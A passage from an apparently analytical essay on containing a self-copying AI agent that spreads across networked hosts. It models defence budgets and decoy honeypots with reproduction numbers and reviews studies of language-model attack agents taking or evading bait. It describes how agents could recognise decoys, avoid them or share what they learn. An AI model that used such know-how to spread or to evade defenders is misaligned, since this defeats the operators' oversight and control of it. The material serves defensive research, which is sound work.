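No experiment has shown an agent choosing its hosts perfectly, so a plan designed for a perfect chooser may waste money, and the waste can be serious when the budget is tight. In the invented population, an agent that makes 3.6 times as many attempts as the original one has a blind R of 1.18 and an R* of 8.64. With one unit of money, the minimax plan lowers R* to 3.18, still far above 1, and blind R to 1.07. The plan designed for blind spread would have lowered blind R to 0.78. If this agent does spread blindly, the minimax plan fails to contain an outbreak that the other plan would have stopped.

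The objection is much weaker when the budget is large enough to contain the agent, because the minimax plan then also does well against agents that choose hosts only moderately well. The table again uses the original agent and the logit rule.

| Sharpness, θ | R, no defence | R, plan for blind spread | R, minimax plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
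| 2 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.88 |

The minimax plan is already better when θ is just over 0.5. Under the plan for blind spread, an agent with that θ would send only about 6% of its attempts to GPU servers, compared with 2% if it chose blindly. At a θ of 2, the plan for blind spread is worse than no defence. Protecting hardened and ordinary servers makes the GPU servers stand out more, so the agent wastes fewer attempts than it would without the defence. This resembles Bier's deflected attacks, and it happens only because the agent's choices were imperfect before the defence was added.

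Relying on an agent's known mistakes is risky for the same reason. In the L and G example, a short-sighted agent always aims at low-compute hosts and has an R of 0.9. Suppose defenders harden those hosts and cut the success rate on them by a fifth. A copy on a low-compute host now makes only 0.72 copies by aiming at its own type, so it switches to GPU hosts, where it makes 0.8. Copies on GPU hosts still aim at low-compute hosts and make 1.44. The agent now alternates between the two types without planning to, and its R rises to √(0.8 × 1.44), or 1.07. R* was 1.2 before the change, so a defender who had calculated it would have known that the network was already unsafe.

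Attackers can also differ from the model by not seeking the highest average return. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, note that security models usually assume an attacker who maximises expected reward, although some real attackers, such as terrorist groups, avoid risk. This difference no longer affects containment once R* is below 1.

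A defender who is unsure how well the agent chooses can use a mixed criterion. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, apply this idea to a government that may face terrorists who are only partly strategic. For host choice, one version is to minimise

(1 − π) × (R under blind spread) + π × R*

where π is the probability that the agent chooses perfectly. With one unit of money and the original agent, the best plan spends nothing on GPU servers if π is below 1.5%, and everything on them if π is above 12%. Between those figures it divides the money. A defender therefore needs only a modest suspicion that the agent chooses its hosts to prefer the minimax plan.

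Averaging two values of R can hide whether each is above or below 1, which matters most. An average of 0.9 could describe two contained outbreaks, or one contained and one growing. A defender with a large enough budget can instead bring R* slightly below 1 and spend the rest against blind spread. In the invented population, spending 0.9 units on GPU servers and 0.05 on each of the other types gives an R* of 0.98 and a blind R of 0.29. If the budget is too small to bring R* below 1, as with the agent that makes 3.6 times as many attempts, the defender has to choose between containing blind spread now and raising the budget to the 2.74 units that would contain any policy.

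## Placing decoy hosts

The plans so far require defenders to find the neglected GPU servers and protect them. Defenders can also add decoy hosts, known in security as honeypots, which look like GPU servers but on which a copy cannot multiply. Legitimate users have little reason to contact a decoy, so an attempt to break into one also alerts defenders.

Some honeypots already imitate machines that run language models. *OllamaDrama* (2026) presents one that imitates servers running Ollama, a program for using models on one's own hardware. It also mentions that a honeypot for several AI services received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses in 20 days.

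A decoy host resembles what ecologists call an ecological trap, a poor habitat that attracts animals because it looks like a good one. Mayflies sometimes lay their eggs in parking lots because the lots look like rivers, according to National Geographic's *Tomorrow's double feature*. Fletcher (2012) distinguishes traps from ordinary sinks, habitats where a population can't sustain itself. Animals can end up in a sink without choosing it, but a trap depends on their choice. Decoys should therefore work best against an agent that chooses its hosts.

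### How many decoys it takes

Suppose defenders add d decoys for every real GPU server in the invented population, and copies cannot tell the two apart. If copies aim only at machines that look like GPU servers, one attempt in 1 + d reaches a real one, so

R = 2.4/(1 + d)

This is below 1 when d is more than 1.4. In a network of 10,000 hosts with 200 GPU servers, that takes just over 280 decoys. They would receive 58% of the agent's attempts.

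The same decoys hardly affect blind spread. They add 2.8% to the number of machines, so blind R falls from 0.328 to 0.319 (0.328/1.028).

Fewer decoys can still limit an outbreak. With one per real server, R is 1.2, and an outbreak among copies that cannot recognise taken hosts would reach about 63 of the 200 GPU servers, instead of 176. The effort of searching also reduces the number of decoys needed. If inspecting a host takes 1% of the effort of an attempt, 0.89 decoys per real server are enough. If copies chose decoys twice as readily as real servers, the number needed would halve.

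Defenders need to know roughly how many real GPU servers there are to dilute them in this way, but they don't have to find them. If the network had 300 instead of 200, then 280 decoys would leave R at 1.24. The decoys must also be where copies search. If the GPU servers were split evenly between two isolated segments and all the decoys were in one of them, R in the other segment would still be 2.4.

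Now suppose the agent recognises a share r of the decoys and skips them at no cost. Only d(1 − r) decoys per real server still work, so

R = 2.4/(1 + d(1 − r))

and the number needed is 1.4/(1 − r). At r = 0.8, that is seven decoys per real server, or 1,400 in the network.

### Removing copies that touch a decoy

Decoys are much more effective if touching one leads defenders to the attacking copy. Suppose there is one decoy per real GPU server, and defenders remove a copy as soon as it touches a decoy. A copy on a GPU server would otherwise make six attempts. Its first attempt reaches a real server with probability 1/2. It makes a second attempt only if the first reached a real server, so the chance that the second also reaches one is 1/4, and so on. The expected number of attempts on real servers is

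1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 0.98

Since 40% of those succeed, R is 0.4 × 0.98, or 0.39. Without removal, the copy would make all six attempts, three of them on real servers, and R would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. (If six is only an average and every attempt carries the same risk of removal by other means, R with decoys and removal is 0.34.)

The table assumes that copies always aim at apparent GPU servers.

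| Decoys per real GPU server | Decoys in the network | R without removal | R with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.35 | 70 | 1.78 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| 1.4 | 280 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

An agent could respond by aiming at other hosts. With removal, the number of attempts a copy makes depends on its targets, so R* is no longer just the largest within-type reproduction number. With one decoy per real server, the agent's best mixture of attempts on ordinary servers and apparent GPU servers gives an R of about 0.65, which is higher than 0.39 but still well below 1.

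Removal also lets defenders contain agents whose copies make many more attempts. If a host type has d decoys per real host and a success rate of s, an attempt produces a new copy with probability s/(1 + d) and leads to the parent's removal with probability d/(1 + d). When d is at least s, removal is at least as likely as a new copy. Since each copy can be removed only once, it then makes fewer than one new copy on average, however many attempts it would otherwise make.

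If defenders apply this rule to all three host types, they need 0.02 × 7,000 = 140 decoys that look like hardened servers, 0.1 × 2,800 = 280 that look like ordinary ones, and 0.4 × 200 = 80 that look like GPU servers. Those 500 decoys would contain even the stronger agent, which makes 3.2 times as many attempts, no matter which hosts it chose. Without removal, containing that agent would take more than 3,000 decoys. Five hundred is enough only if agents can't tell decoys from real hosts and every touch leads to removal. If agents skipped 80% of decoys, defenders would need 2,500. If instead only half of all touches led to removal, they would need 1,000.

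### Trap cells for viruses

Dennehy, Friedenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Virus population extinction via ecological traps*, tested decoy hosts on phi-6, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). They mixed suitable bacteria with either neutral cells, which the phage cannot use, or trap cells, which it attaches to but cannot multiply in.

The trap cells were mutants of the phage's usual host. The New York Times (2007) explains that phi-6 attaches to hairs on the bacteria and gets in when the bacteria retract the hairs. The mutants grow many extra hairs but cannot retract them. The researchers let the phages multiply in a mixture of normal and trap cells, moved a small sample to start a new colony, and repeated this. When the share of trap cells was above a threshold, the phages had disappeared by the start of the third round.

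Neutral cells had a much smaller effect, and phage populations kept growing fast among them as long as some suitable bacteria were present. This is probably because a phage that fails to attach to a neutral cell can still find a host, while one that attaches to a trap cell cannot. For an AI agent, a neutral cell is like an unsuitable computer that a copy can dismiss without effort, and a trap cell is like a decoy.

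Hosts that a phage cannot enter hinder it more if its numbers fall while it searches. In *Phage-Resistant Phase-Variant Sub-populations Mediate Herd Immunity*, Turkington, Morozov and colleagues (2019) passed a different phage through a series of bacterial cultures and diluted it tenfold at each transfer. The phage often died out when more than 34% of the cultures were resistant, even though the resistant cultures did not attract it. Unsuitable computers can likewise slow an AI agent if it takes time to rule each one out.

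Traps have also worked in animals, though less completely. The New York Times describes mice that Robert Finberg and colleagues engineered so that a virus would attach to their red blood cells, where it cannot multiply. Virus levels in many organs were 1% to 10% of those in normal mice. All the normal mice died within a week, while a third of the engineered mice were still alive after two weeks. Finberg's experiments could not show how many more traps would have been needed to eliminate the virus.

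The number of traps needed could be a serious obstacle to using the method in people. Dominik Wodarz, a specialist in virus ecology, doubted that doctors could add enough, since a millilitre of blood can contain as many as 10 million HIV particles. Paul Turner, who led the phage study, acknowledged that viruses might also evolve to avoid the traps. In *Biologists 'trick' viruses into extinction* (2007), he compares the method to trap crops, which farmers plant to attract insects so that only those plants need spraying.

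### Decoys against worms that choose networks

Decoys can also mislead a worm about where vulnerable machines are. The self-learning worm that Chen and Ji proposed estimates which networks have the most vulnerable machines and aims more attempts at those. *Misleading and Defeating Importance-Scanning Malware Propagation*, by Gu, Chen and colleagues, describes a defence against it called a white hole, a large block of unused addresses that respond as if they belonged to vulnerable machines. This makes the surrounding network appear to have more vulnerable machines than it does.

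If there are N real vulnerable machines and U decoy addresses, and the worm observes a share b of the real ones, the white hole divides the early infection rate by about

(bN + U)/(bN)

When the worm observes every real machine (b = 1), the slowdown factor is 1 + U/N, which is equivalent to 1 + d for GPU servers. Defenders can lower b by detecting the worm's early survey and blocking it from real machines. With 12,000 vulnerable machines and 48,000 decoy addresses, the white hole slows the worm fivefold if b is 1 and 41-fold if b is 0.1.

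This misdirection slows a worm but does not stop it, because infected machines keep making attempts. Gu and colleagues added tarpits, which stall an infected machine by holding its connection open. In simulations based on the real distributions of the Witty worm's victims and of web servers, the combination almost halted the spread.

| Simulated worm | Vulnerable machines | Decoy addresses, b = 1 | Decoy addresses, b = 0.1 |
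|---|---|---|---|
| Like Witty | 12,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Like Code Red | 360,000 | 32,768 | 8,192 |

An earlier study that Gu and colleagues cite found that stopping a worm that does not target crowded networks takes at least 262,144 tarpit addresses, eight times as many as the Code Red-like worm required with b = 1. The targeted worm is easier to trap because the white hole imitates the crowded networks it targets.

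The simulations assume that a connection caught in a tarpit stays stuck indefinitely. Gu and colleagues expect that worms might eventually adapt and that tarpits would then hold them for only a limited time.

### Whether AI agents take the bait

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented one of the early sets of decoys designed for language-model agents in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, and several groups have since measured how agents respond. None of these tests involved a self-copying agent, so they estimate recognition and removal rather than R.

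In the largest comparison, language models took bait more often than people did. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a report by the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a test in which 21 models examined 174 samples, such as file listings and web requests, and marked what they would attack. The models took the bait in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers.

When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases but still attacked 73% of them. The r in the decoy formula should therefore be the share of decoys that agents avoid, not the share they notice. If an agent avoided 27% of decoys, defenders would need 1.9 decoys per real GPU server instead of 1.4.

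But decoys did not significantly reduce the models' attacks on real weaknesses, while they reduced people's by 22%. A model in this test could mark both the bait and the real weakness without penalty. Decoys draw an agent's attempts away from real targets only if its attempts are limited, as they are for a copy that defenders will eventually remove.

The test also gave each model a single prompt, with no tools or memory. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that the test's results conflict with an experiment by the company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Agents may avoid decoys more often when their choices have consequences for them, but wariness could also make them skip real targets.

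An agent can recognize far more decoys when it is prepared to look for them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt prepared it for the task and in 19% when it did not. If the agent skipped every decoy it identified, defenders would need about 47 decoys per real GPU server in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Removal would reduce the first number to about 11, which is still 2,200 decoys for 200 real servers.

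### Whether decoys protect real targets

Decoys protect a real target poorly when the agent can easily reach both. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested deceptive responses against eight attack agents, whose success rate against the real target fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%. In a small trial in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy, found a real leaked key and took the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each kind of decoy, so the trial doesn't show how often this would happen.

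Decoys that adapt to the agent can keep it occupied for longer. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fixed decoys influenced less than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps on average. Their own system uses a small language model to add files, passwords and services to the decoy as the agent explores it. It drew 49.9% of the agents' actions, about the share that one decoy per real server would draw in the invented population. Four models attacked 15 web applications with up to three tries each, and none got into a real target. Of the agents' reports that they had finished, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded may stop trying, in which case the 49.9% would understate how well the decoy protects real hosts.

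Decoys make a bigger difference when they help defenders remove the attacker than when they only distract it. *Perry* (2025) tested decoys in several simulated company networks, including a 50-host replica of the network in the Equifax data breach. In that replica, two scripted attackers reached all their goals when there were no decoys. They reached 86% and 99% of their goals when defenders added ten honeypots and 50 false passwords, and 3% and 0% when detailed monitoring also showed when an attacker touched a decoy. *Perry* also tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spent about 90% of its commands on decoys. It stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of ten with each kind of decoy, a difference too small to mean much.

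Ghifiardi's main experiment separates the effect of a decoy from the effect of fixing the weakness. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked a small service that leaked a real key, and it stole records in all 20 sessions. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model stole records in none of 20 sessions. He then put a false key where the leak had been and blocked any client that used it. The model again stole records in none of 20 sessions, and the defence cut it off in 19 of them.

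The false key therefore prevented no additional thefts, but the experiment had only one target. In a network, cutting off a copy could also protect the hosts that it would have tried next. If defenders removed copies after 95% of decoy touches, R with one decoy per real GPU server would be 0.41, close to the 0.39 for certain removal. (Blocking a client from one service is easier than removing a copy from its host, so 95% may be optimistic.)

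In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent used the false key instead of the correct one it had been given, and lost its access. As more companies use AI agents for routine work, contact with a decoy will become weaker evidence of an attack. Ghifiardi recommends reversible responses, such as a 15-minute block.

Defenders can also move an attacker to a decoy instead of waiting for it to choose one. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a web application's code and plan false pages and passwords for it. Once a client used a false page or password, or attacked a predicted weak point, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies used in 2026.

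| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with decoys were missing or invalid. On the 30 tasks that ARTEX completed without decoys and that also had a valid run with them, the upper end of the 95% interval for the compromise rate is 11.6%. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute.

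ARTEX's attacks succeeded on the duplicate in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. ARTEX also reported false secrets as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defence, while Opus 4.8 did so in none of its 80. Roh and colleagues did not test whether moving the attacker works better than simply blocking it. Each test also had only one attacker, whose requests the router could always identify.

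### How decoys can fail

A decoy does harm if copies can multiply on it. If a share u of decoys are as useful to copies as real GPU servers, then

R = 2.4(1 + ud)/(1 + d)

At u = 20%, defenders need 2.7 decoys per real server instead of 1.4. If u is above 42%, no number of decoys is enough, and each one adds another good host. The risk is greatest for realistic decoys on which attacks really work, such as Roh and colleagues' duplicate, so defenders have to isolate them from other machines.

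Decoys can become ineffective during an outbreak if copies of the agent learn to recognise them. With three decoys per real server and no removal, R starts at 0.6 but rises above 1 once copies avoid more than 53% of the decoys. This could happen quickly if copies share what they have learned.

Even if agents learn nothing, decoys need upkeep. If defenders start with two decoys per real server and 10% of the remaining decoys break down or become outdated each month, R will rise above 1 during the fourth month. Creating decoys may be cheap, since Roh and colleagues' plans typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application, but those figures exclude running and updating the decoys.

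Finally, decoys may push spread onto other host types. The original agent has an R of 0.5 on ordinary servers, so this shift does not threaten containment. But the stronger agent has an R of 1.6 there, and decoys that imitate only GPU servers cannot bring its R* below that. In *Perry*, for example, concentrating decoys in the most critical part of a network slowed a scripted attacker by a factor of 3.2 but let it take less important hosts.

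Defenders can distinguish these failures by comparing attempts on decoys with attempts on real GPU servers.

| Failure | Attempts on decoys | Attempts on real GPU servers | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can use the decoys | No fall | No fall | New copies whose parent ran on a decoy |
| Agents recognise the decoys | Fall | Rise | Working, up-to-date decoys also receive fewer attempts |
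| Decoys break down or become outdated | Fall | Rise | Only the neglected decoys receive fewer attempts |
| Spread moves to other types | Fall | Fall | Copies on ordinary servers make more new copies on other ordinary servers |

The table compares attempts per active copy, because all the totals fall when an outbreak shrinks. The ratio of attempts on decoys to attempts on real servers also gives an estimate of r. With 1.4 decoys per real server, an agent that recognises no decoys should make 140 attempts on decoys for every 100 on real servers. If it makes only 28, it is avoiding 80% of the decoys. Neglected servers may keep no record of attempts, so defenders may have to measure this ratio with a known agent in a test network.
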